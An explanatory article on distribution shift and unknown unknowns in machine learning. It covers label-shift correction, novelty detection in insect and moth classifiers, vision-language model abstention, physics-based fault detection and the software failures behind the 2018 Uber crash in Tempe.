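# Unknown unknowns and distribution shift: where purely data-driven models fail, and what probabilistic, causal and logical structure can do about it

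## What a model trained on data assumes, and how the assumption fails

Machine learning gets computers to perform a task by fitting a mathematical function to examples of it. Many of today's AI systems are purely data-driven models. Engineers choose a very flexible function, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the examples determine almost everything about how it behaves. In a structured model, people fix part of the form beforehand by deciding which variables exist and which depend on which, or by writing in a logical rule or a law of physics, and leave the rest to the data. The difference between the two kinds of model is one of degree.

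Conditions can change after a model is trained. A hospital may buy a new scanner, a disease may become more common, or a new disease may appear. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use follow a different probability distribution from its training data. An input is called out-of-distribution if it would have been very improbable, or impossible, in training. Purely data-driven models often fail on such inputs, sometimes with high stated confidence. Many researchers expect built-in probabilistic, causal or logical structure to help, but the evidence is mixed.

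### What training does

Suppose an engineer has N examples, each pairing an input x, such as a photograph, with the correct output y, such as the name of the animal in it. A loss function L turns every mistake into a number, and training searches among the available functions f for one with a small average loss:

average loss = [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(x_N), y_N)] / N

Textbooks call this average the empirical risk. Users care about the true risk, the expected loss over everything the function will receive in use. Nobody has the full distribution needed to compute the true risk, so people use the empirical risk instead. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that this substitution is sound when the examples are independent draws from the same distribution on which people will later use the function. With enough examples, the empirical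 risk converges to the true risk, and a function that minimises the empirical risk comes close to minimising the true risk.

A very flexible model can memorise its training examples, so engineers penalise complexity during training and hold some examples back for a final test. But the held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so a good score on them is evidence only that the model will do well on more data of that kind.

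Dietterich (2017) said in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, an address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that learning theory provides guarantees only when the training and test distributions are equal. This is slightly too strong, because a line of theory that *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues bounds the error in a new domain by the error in the old one plus a measure of the distance between the two. But we can calculate that bound only if we know the distance or an upper limit on it, and we know neither for a change that nobody anticipated.

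### Equally good functions that disagree

More than one function can score perfectly on the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many functions with equally good held-out scores. Which function it returns then depends on arbitrary choices.

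D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic model with no neural network in it. The model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. New infections occur at the rate β(I/N)S, where β measures transmission, and people recover at the rate I/D, where D is the average number of days someone is infectious. Early on, nearly everybody is susceptible, so S is close to N and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day and practically the same curve at the start. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and the values of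 β and D that the fitting returned depended on where the search started.

This is a structured model, and its equations were exactly right because the researchers had generated the data from them, but its forecast still failed. Epidemiologists work around this problem by using facts from outside the case counts, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

Neural networks leave far more room for the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary starting point of training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted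 its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger network with much broader training kept 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated images, so scale improved robustness considerably, but its copies still differed several times more on those images than on ordinary ones.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that engineers compute empirical risk on data from the training domain, so they cannot use it to rank functions by how they behave elsewhere. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), two models trained on the same dataset can differ widely even on typical inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest intervention on which two equally well-fitting models would disagree, so that an experiment could decide between them.

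### How a distribution can change

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each answer is correct. P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given an input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer.

Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Label shift changes P(y) but not P(x | y), as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter but each case looks much the same on an X-ray as it did in summer. Concept shift changes P(y | x) itself, as when a medical body lowers the blood pressure threshold for hypertension, so that some readings once correctly labelled normal now count as hypertension. A model may also meet a category that was absent from training.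 Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier whose only categories are dog and cat.

Authors use these terms differently, which makes results hard to compare. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts new classes as feature shift, its name for covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats them separately as semantic shift, Hodge and colleagues use a new class as an example of label shift, and Tamang and colleagues group new classes with concept shift. It seems better to keep new classes separate, because reweighting a model's existing answers cannot produce a new one such as "fox".

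Covariate shift causes errors in regions where training examples were scarce. The data constrained the function only weakly there, so functions that fit the training data equally well give different predictions. A function that had learned P(y | x) everywhere would still be right, because covariate shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged.

Someone who sees only new inputs, without the correct answers, often cannot tell which kind of shift has happened. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, so the inputs have changed. Under covariate shift, a patient with a given cough is as likely to have pneumonia as before, whereas under label shift the same cough is now a much stronger sign of it. Lipton and colleagues point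 out that the problem has no solution without some assumption about what the old and new distributions share. They assume label shift because diseases cause symptoms, and an outbreak need not change how a disease presents. This causal knowledge came from medicine and could not have been learned from the inputs alone.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is something uncertain that a model can represent and assign a probability to, such as the pneumonia rate in January. An unknown unknown affects the outcome, but the model does not represent it at all. Dietterich uses this distinction to divide the history of AI into three periods.

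From 1958 to 1984, AI researchers worked on known knowns, such as theorem proving, chess and planning in toy worlds of blocks. The only uncertainty in these problems comes from unfinished computation, and more search removes it. Around 1980, researchers began to work on known unknowns. In medical diagnosis, for example, a program receives symptoms and must infer a hidden disease. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and colleagues developed practical ways to define a joint probability distribution over many such variables and update it with observations. Dietterich holds that a third period has now begun, in which systems must act sensibly despite unknown unknowns, the things their models omit.

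Dietterich argues mainly that nobody can build a complete model of the world, because of two old problems in AI. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but there must also be no potato in the tail pipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action. Dietterich also argues that a complete model would need an enormous number of training examples, because in learning theory the error rate grows roughly with the model's complexity divided by the size of its training set.

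The argument from data is weaker now, because modern networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples and still perform well on fresh data from the same source, and because training sets have become enormous. In a later lecture, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) takes account of these changes and distinguishes the modelled universe, which a system can represent, from the known universe of its designers and the possible universe beyond both. In a narrow system, the modelled universe covers the task and little else. For large language models and other foundation models, which engineers train on very broad data, Dietterich judges the modelled universe nearly identical to the known one, but warns that the learned knowledge may be unreliable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly notes that such models still make occasional unacceptable errors under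 distribution shift.

Even a model of everything people know would still face the qualification problem, because it would lack what nobody knows yet. Dietterich's examples are COVID, when it first appeared in chest X-rays, and the Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board that may turn up in front of an automated car. Detecting such novelties is a field of its own, and its best-documented early failure involved one of Dietterich's insect classifiers.

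### Kinds of structure, and what people want from them

Probabilistic structure splits a prediction into separate quantities, such as how common a disease is and how accurate a test is, and combines them by the rules of probability. Causal structure records which variables influence which, in the hope that these relations will hold in a new setting where a correlation may not. Logical structure consists of rules that every output must obey, for instance that a car must not enter a junction on a red light. Physical structure consists of equations, such as the conservation of energy, that hold whatever the training data contained.

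Dietterich lists probabilistic methods among the tools for known unknowns. His tools for unknown unknowns include causal models, anomaly detectors, ensembles (sets of models used together) and adding more knowledge. Each piece of added knowledge may be wrong, and inference then spreads the error through the rest of the model, a risk that advocates of structure sometimes overlook.

Calibration is one of three properties people hope to gain from structure. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is always relative to some population. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks for grading eye disease that were identical except for the random seed. The two networks had nearly the same calibration on images from each of the four camera types used in training, but their calibration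 differed markedly on a fifth type not used in training.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Dietterich uses the word more widely, to include robustness to operators' mistakes, badly stated goals, cyberattack, errors in a model and gaps in the model. Distribution shift and unknown unknowns concern the last two.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated set. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. A test score gives no such guarantee, because a model's average loss can be tiny even if one input in a million leads to a disaster. A proof rules out that disaster if the specification forbids it and the input is in the stated set. The 2024 lecture calls for more than statistical guarantees and raises the question of whether anyone could verify that a learned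 model varies smoothly, that its uncertainty estimates are correct and that it contains no spurious correlations.

Safety engineers already use a looser kind of stated set, the operational design domain, which is a written description of the conditions a system is designed for. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only inside this domain. The domain of a car built for Europe excludes Chinese road signs. But the car's sign detector may never have learned a rare European sign that lies inside the domain, because only a handful of training images showed it.

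### One test in two populations

Keeping a medical test's sensitivity and specificity separate from the prevalence of the disease makes it possible to recalculate what a positive result means when the prevalence changes. For example, a test is positive for 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 450 of every 1,000 patients are ill and test positive, and 50 are healthy and test positive, so a positive result means a 90% probability of disease. A health service then uses the test to screen a population where 5% have the disease. Of every 1,000 people, 45 are ill and test positive, and 95 are healthy and test positive, so the probability of disease after a positive result is 45/140, or about 32%.

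A classifier fitted to the clinic's records gives every positive result a 90% probability of disease, wherever it is used. It was perfectly calibrated in the clinic, but in the screening programme about two in three of its positive calls are false alarms. A model that keeps prevalence as a separate term stores the ratio 0.9/0.1 = 9 and multiplies it by the odds of disease before the test. The clinic's odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, or 90%, and the screening programme's odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, or 32%. Using this model in a new setting requires the new prevalence but no retraining.

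The method of Lipton and colleagues estimates the prevalence from test results whose correct answers are unknown. If a share π of the population is ill, the share of positive results is r = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (r − 0.1)/0.8. The screening programme produces 14% positives, which gives an estimated prevalence of 5%. When there are many diseases, the calculation becomes a set of linear equations built from the classifier's confusion matrix. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so engineers can add this structure to a purely data-driven model without changing the model itself. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proposes calibrating the classifier's probabilities on held-out data before correcting them for prevalence.

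Correcting a test's results for a new prevalence depends on its sensitivity and specificity staying the same. Medical teaching encourages this assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, advises readers to treat both as inherently stable for practical purposes, though it concedes that they sometimes vary. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) disagree in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, because tests mostly misclassify people close to the diagnostic cut-off, and populations differ in how many such people they contain. In their hypothetical case, a study comparing hospital patients who have a bacterial infection with orthopaedic patients puts a test's sensitivity and specificity at 97% each. A family doctor who uses these figures and corrects properly for a local prevalence of 10% concludes that a positive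 result means a 78% probability of infection. A study in the general population puts sensitivity at 72% and specificity at 92%, which makes the probability 50%. This is a problem for the label-shift assumption, because doctors would want to correct for prevalence when a test moves from hospital to general practice, and the same move changes the test's accuracy.

The correction can also make predictions worse. Suppose prevalence in the clinic stays at 50%, but new equipment lowers the sensitivity to 70%. The share of positive results falls from 50% to 40%, and the formula gives an estimated prevalence of about 38%. For a patient with a negative result, the true probability of disease is 25%, but the uncorrected classifier gives 10% and the corrected model gives 6%.

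Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, found this happening with real images. They trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in breast tumours, using images from two scanners and testing on a third. On one unfamiliar scanner, a network classified 21% of the cells as positive when the true share was 35%. Three prevalence corrections, including the method of Lipton and colleagues, estimated the share at between 4% and 9%. Across the scanners, the corrections cut the network's F1 score, which reflects both missed cells and false alarms and is at most 1, from 0.725 to between 0.52 and 0.55. The true share had barely changed from training, so no correction was needed. *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) also reports that prevalence correction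 does not always help with cell images. Gao and colleagues raised F1 to 0.762 by moving the small network's threshold until its output matched the predictions of a large foundation model, also data-driven but more broadly trained, on the same unlabelled images. This was level with the F1 from a threshold chosen using the true labels.

A disease that is missing from the model causes a different error. In the screening programme, 5% of people have the original disease. If another 10% now have a new disease that also turns the test positive nine times in ten, positive results rise to 22%. The formula attributes them all to the original disease or to false positives, so it returns a prevalence of 15%. The corrected model then gives anyone with a positive result a 61% probability of having the original disease, when the true figure is about 20%. Lipton and colleagues' method excludes this case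 by assuming that every category in the new population appeared in training. More test results would not help, because the share of positives is 22% whether 15% of people have the original disease or 5% have the original and 10% have the new one.

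## An insect classifier shown things it has no category for

The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys freshwater streams every year by identifying the insects that live in them, because the mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water. Field workers net the insects, and experts identify each one at least to its genus, which is slow. Around 2010, Dietterich and colleagues at Oregon State University built a computer vision system to identify the insects from photographs. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and the trained system classified about 90% of its test images correctly.

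When the researchers considered using the system on real net samples, they realised that the samples would also contain things such as leaves, twigs, worms and insects from outside the 54 groups. The system would have labelled each of these as one of the 54 groups. In the 2024 lecture, Dietterich put the number of freshwater insect species at about 1,200 in the United States and 76,000 worldwide.

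### Why the classifier always gives one of its 54 answers

The group had used discriminative training, which learns only the boundaries between categories. These boundaries divide the space of all possible images into 54 regions, and a picture of a twig has to fall into one of them. Generative training produces a model of what each category looks like, which could in principle assign the twig a low probability under all 54. But discriminatively trained models usually classify the known categories more accurately.

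Neural network classifiers have the same problem. The network computes a score for each category, called a logit and written ℓ, and converts the logits into probabilities:

P(category k) = exp(ℓₖ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓ₅₄)]

The probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. With three categories, for example, an image with logits of 10, 4 and 4 gets a 99.5% probability for the first. An image with logits of 2, −4 and −4 gets the same probability, although it matches all three categories much less closely.

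Novel items only sometimes fell near the boundaries and got the low-confidence predictions that the researchers had hoped to use to reject them. With the confidence threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the system rejected over 20% of the images from the 54 groups and accepted over 20% of the images of novel objects. Dietterich judged this unacceptable. If a net holds 200 insects from the 54 groups and 800 other things, a system with 20% error rates accepts 160 of each, so half of the final count should not be there.

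A low-confidence rule works badly here because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar kind of input and confident about a novel one. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists four threats to a classifier: ambiguous features, noisy labels, sparse training data near the input, and a category that was absent from training. Confidence is a sensible measure of the first two, but nothing in training connects it to the last. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, argues that adding a "garbage" category for unwanted inputs is not enough either. Such a category can only contain examples of the kinds of garbage that somebody thought to collect.

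### Screening inputs before classifying them

Another approach puts an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector gives each input x a score A(x) for how unusual it is compared with the training examples. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, the classifier assigns it a category.

Dietterich describes a test of this design on a standard dataset of printed letters. The group trained an isolation forest on only the letters A and B, then showed it all 26. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if only a few splits isolate it. This detector beat a rule based on the classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject 50% of the As and Bs.

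Detection gets easier if the user can wait. A statistical test can compare the latest few hundred inputs with the few hundred before them and detect a change in the mixture that would not be visible in any single input, although it would not identify which inputs were new. The delay would be acceptable in a stream survey but not in an automated car encountering its first Onewheel.

### The familiarity hypothesis

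A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, before computing the logits. Looking for outliers among these features is a poor way to detect novel images. In an experiment that Dietterich reports, a network learned 80 categories of small photographs and was then shown images from 20 new ones. The experiment measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. An isolation forest on the features scored 0.51 and a nearest-neighbour method 0.44. Treating an image as novel when its largest logit was low scored 0.72, and using the largest probability instead scored 0.67.

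Outlier detectors flag points that lie outside the rest of the data, but most of the novel images lay in the middle of it, near the centre of the feature space. Training had moved images of the known categories away from the centre.

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis as an explanation. Each feature responds to a pattern that helped separate the training categories, and a logit is a weighted sum of features. A novel object contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer features and its logits are lower. The network therefore detects only that familiar features are missing. If a network was never trained on elephants, its largest logit for an elephant will be low because the head activates few known features, and the trunk and tusks contribute nothing. A network that has learned to recognize elephants will classify an elephant with wings as an elephant,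 because the wings don't affect the elephant score.

To test the hypothesis, they needed to know which features respond to the object and which to the background. They used photographs in which people had outlined each object, trained a network on eight categories, and held out seven others as novel. They then blurred the object heavily, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. If a feature's activation fell, it must have been responding at least partly to the object. Next, they measured how much each feature contributed to the largest logit on the novel images. Features that detect the presence of something on the object and count in favour of a category accounted for almost all the variation in the novelty score.

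The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will make it look novel. Blurring the familiar objects did cut AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. Under the same hypothesis, training on extra categories should help because it gives the network more features. Adding 80 categories to the training of a ten-category classifier raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

The 2024 lecture gives a range of 0.73 to 0.91 for the maximum-logit method's scores, although some of the results above are lower. Some novel images fall within a cluster of known ones, and no threshold can separate them. Dietterich concludes that detecting novelty itself requires distances or a joint distribution over features. A network trained on birds and elephants may have features for wings and trunks, but it also needs some record that the two do not occur together.

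### New species that look like old ones

Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, trained moth classifiers for three regions on over two million photographs and compared 38 methods for detecting unfamiliar species. They tested the methods on unfamiliar moths from in and around each region, on moths from Australia, and on spiders and insects other than moths. The nearby moths were the hardest to detect, probably because they are more closely related to the known species. Scoring each photograph by the classifier's largest probability gave an AUROC of about 0.87 on these moths in all three regions, and most of the more elaborate methods did worse.

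The maximum logit scored only 0.74 and 0.71 on nearby moths in North America and Europe, so its advantage in Dietterich's experiments does not carry over to every problem. A new moth may have nearly all the features of several known species. Its logits would then stay high, while its probability would be split among those species. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, likewise found that the best scoring rule depends on how similar the new categories are to the old ones. A network can confidently mistake a new category for a similar known one, which Lang calls a "familiarity trap". Lang proposes training that discourages features shared across categories.

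Chen and colleagues also ran a test much like the blurring experiment. Covering the moth in each picture reduced AUROC from 0.80 to 0.47, no better than guessing. Covering the background reduced it only to 0.76, so the classifier was mostly responding to the moth.

Chen and colleagues found that broader training helped. They compared two copies of the same network, one pretrained on everyday photographs and the other taken from BioCLIP, a large model trained on images of many living species. The BioCLIP copy scored 0.90 on nearby moths against 0.85, even after they removed every test species that BioCLIP had seen. The choice of extra training examples mattered about as much. One method scored 0.90 on nearby moths in Central America when it was trained to reject other moth species, but 0.85 when it was trained to reject general photographs.

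*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the score for nearby Central American moths to 0.96. The method learns a separate rejection boundary around each known species, using photographs of other species that the network tends to confuse with it. It also adds some structure through a check against the names of species, genera and families, and an optional check on where the photograph was taken. Almost all the improvement on nearby moths came from the learned boundaries, while the taxonomic check mainly helped with things that were not moths.

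The location check raised AUROC on Australian moths from 0.987 to 0.997, which is not surprising if their photographs were taken in Australia. It made detection slightly worse on photographs that Chen and colleagues had collected on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. These photographs are the most realistic test, because 59 of the 133 unfamiliar species in them are probably new to science. When CUBE caught 95% of the unfamiliar moths, it wrongly rejected 16% of known ones without the location check and 19.5% with it.

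A false alarm rate of 16% is far better than the 50% in the letter experiment, though the tasks are different. It would still create a lot of work for taxonomists. Open-Insect has 18,163 test photographs of known Central American moths and 197 from the island. Catching 187 of the 197 would also mean flagging about 2,900 photographs of known species, so only 6% of the flagged photographs would show anything new.

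### Models that can name almost anything

Vision-language models learn from very large collections of images and text and have no fixed list of categories. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) argues that a label list therefore no longer determines what is unknown to such a model. It proposes calling a concept out-of-distribution for a model if the match between the image and the concept's name does not exceed that model's recognition threshold, so the same image can be familiar to one model and novel to another.

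This breadth solves part of the insect problem. *Scout* (2026) describes wildlife cameras that run a small classifier and sometimes consult a large vision-language model over the network. Scout uses the large model's answers to teach the small classifier new categories. On species outside the small classifier's starting list, where a classifier with a fixed list would have scored zero, Scout reached 54% to 59% accuracy. Sending every image to the large model gave 57% to 65% but used much more energy.

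The large model can correctly name only species that people have already named, but it may also offer a name for an insect from an undescribed species. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models insects from well-documented species and from rare or possibly undescribed ones, and told them to answer "Unknown" when unsure. GPT-4.1 offered a species name for 61% of the documented insects but correctly abstained on only 55% of the novel ones. Claude 3 Opus correctly abstained on 88% of the novel insects but never named a species for a documented one. The models differed much more in how readily they abstained than in how well they could tell the two groups apart.

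Those models are now well out of date, but 2026 studies find related errors. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), 6% to 10% of small models' open-ended answers were correctly formed names of species that do not exist. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that every model it tested hallucinated most on images containing none of the standard categories. *DeepTaxon* (2026) tries to avoid relying on the model's memory by retrieving reference photographs of candidate species. The model compares the new image with these photographs before deciding whether it shows a known species or a new one.

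### What can be proved about detection

A detector can have a guaranteed detection rate without labelled examples of novel items, but only under strong assumptions. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) gives conditions under which a detector will, with high probability, catch a chosen share of novel items. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual form of guarantee in learning theory.

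The method compares anomaly scores in a clean sample of known items with scores in a mixed sample from the field. If a share α of the field items are novel, then for any threshold

share of novel items below it = [share of field items below it − (1 − α) × share of known items below it] / α

Suppose α is 20%, and that 50% of known items and 41% of field items score below some threshold. Known items account for 0.8 × 50 = 40 of those 41 percentage points. The remaining point comes from novel items, which make up 20 points of the field data, so the detector would miss 1/20, or 5%, of them at this threshold. If the field figure were 42%, it would miss 10%. A small sampling error can therefore double the estimated miss rate, which helps explain why the guarantee needs more data than ordinary guarantees about accuracy.

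The calculation is close to the prevalence correction of Lipton and colleagues and has a similar weakness. It needs α, or at least an upper limit on it, because an underestimate makes the detector miss more novel items than the guarantee allows. The 2018 paper had no method guaranteed to supply such a limit. The calculation also assumes that novelties come from one well-defined distribution, so that the novel items in the field sample are representative of later ones. That is reasonable for twigs in a stream, but it gives no protection against new kinds of object that were absent from the field sample.

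### Faults that leave the data looking normal

Some failures produce no unusual readings. For example, a drone's rudder might swing evenly between −10 and +10 degrees, with the drone turning at 0.5 times the rudder angle. If a wiring fault reverses the response, the turning rate becomes −0.5 times the angle. As long as the rudder keeps moving as it did, each sensor still produces the same values as often as before, so a detector that checks each sensor separately for readings far from normal finds nothing.

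In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) use "unknown unknown" only for situations that were absent from development and testing, and in which the system's dynamics change without any distribution shift in its data. This is much narrower than the usual meaning, which is something that matters and that the model does not represent. A twig shown to the insect classifier would not meet their definition, because its image differs from the training images.

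The paper introduces eight benchmarks in which the training data contain ordinary anomalies and the test data also contain changes in dynamics. Papernotes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a third-party summary, lists six simulated sets, covering aircraft, drones and insulin delivery, and two real ones, covering a blocked drug-delivery tube and epileptic seizures. Statistical tests on the raw signals found no significant difference between normal operation and these failures.

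Banerjee and Gupta's own method, SPIE-AD, looks for changes in the equations that govern the system. It assumes that a few terms with fixed coefficients describe how the signals change over time. It cuts the recording into windows and estimates the coefficients in each. The drone example has one coefficient, which changes from 0.5 to −0.5. According to Papernotes, the method then multiplies the new coefficients by those from each normal window, adds up the products and averages over the windows. For the drone, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in normal operation and −0.25 after the fault. SPIE-AD uses a second set of normal windows to set the normal range, and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it.

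The range comes from conformal inference, a statistical technique that guarantees a limit on how often normal windows trigger a false alarm, without assuming a particular distribution. It does not guarantee that the method will catch any particular share of faults. *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2024) had already combined conformal inference with physics-based models learned from operating data.

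SPIE-AD outperformed existing detectors on all eight benchmarks and on six other datasets. Banerjee and Gupta also found that generous scoring explained much of the earlier detectors' reputation. Under a common practice called point adjustment, if a fault lasts for 100 readings and the detector flags one, the scorer counts all 100 as detected. Many researchers also chose their alarm thresholds using the test data. With both practices, even simple procedures with no learning could match or beat the leading detectors.

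The scores reported in Papernotes do not support its conclusion that purely data-driven methods are powerless against such failures. Without point adjustment, SPIE-AD had an F1 score of 0.92 on one simulated aircraft fault, against 0.80 for a data-driven neural network. The scores were 0.70 and 0.58 for the blocked tube, but 0.92 and 0.14 for an insulin cartridge fault. SPIE-AD estimates its coefficients from the same data, so the changed relationship between the signals must be present there. Assuming a simple form for the equations makes the change much easier to find. This helps with aircraft and insulin pumps, whose behaviour a short set of equations can describe, but nobody has such equations for the contents of a stream net.

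## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian the software did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's records. Unlike the insect classifier, Uber's software had a category for objects it could not identify. It put Herzberg in that category several times, but the part of the system that predicted movement had no sensible way to handle objects in that category.

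### How the software predicted movement

The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, carried radars, cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distances with laser light. The software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of its category and from its tracking history, the positions recorded so far. For example, it usually assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

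The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other". It treated the object as stationary, and counted it as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the SUV's path. Pedestrians also got no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still use a pedestrian's measured velocity to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the object's category changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

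The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms, but by 2018 engineers normally trained neural networks to classify objects in lidar and camera data. The goals, the treatment of tracking history and the limits on braking were design decisions.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
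|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

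The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Most times it changed her category, it wrongly predicted that she would stay still. If the category then stayed the same, it wrongly predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic.

A straight line through the pedestrian's discarded positions would have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead, however the software classified her. The NTSB's measurements of the road imply that she walked roughly 10 feet in the 1.7 seconds after the first detection, or about 6 feet per second, which brought her to the edge of the left lane. At that pace, 3.9 seconds later she would be 23 feet further across the road, in the right-hand lane, just as the SUV arrived.

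### The braking delay and the operator

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, of 5 m/s³. In such cases the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

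The late prediction probably mattered more than the delay. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, the SUV would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking within Uber's limits for all 1.2 seconds would have slowed it by only about 8 mph.

Uber relied on the human operator to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named the actual operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. People are bad at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had nevertheless gone from two operators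 per vehicle to one about five months before the crash.

### A gap that people at Uber knew about

Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. In the terms of Dietterich's 2024 lecture, such crossings were in the designers' known universe but largely missing from the system's modelled universe, so they were unknown unknowns only for the software. The gap was in the structured part of the software. Unstable classification is an ordinary error for a learned component, and a predictor that kept the tracking history could have tolerated it.

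The learned part of the system also failed. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, though she was in plain view of the lidar. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk in one passage and to the general difficulty of identifying objects in another. If the first explanation is right, an assumption about where pedestrians occur affected the classification as well as the predicted path.

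A simpler structured system might have saved Herzberg. The SUV had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated this system on 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. It avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a real car at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

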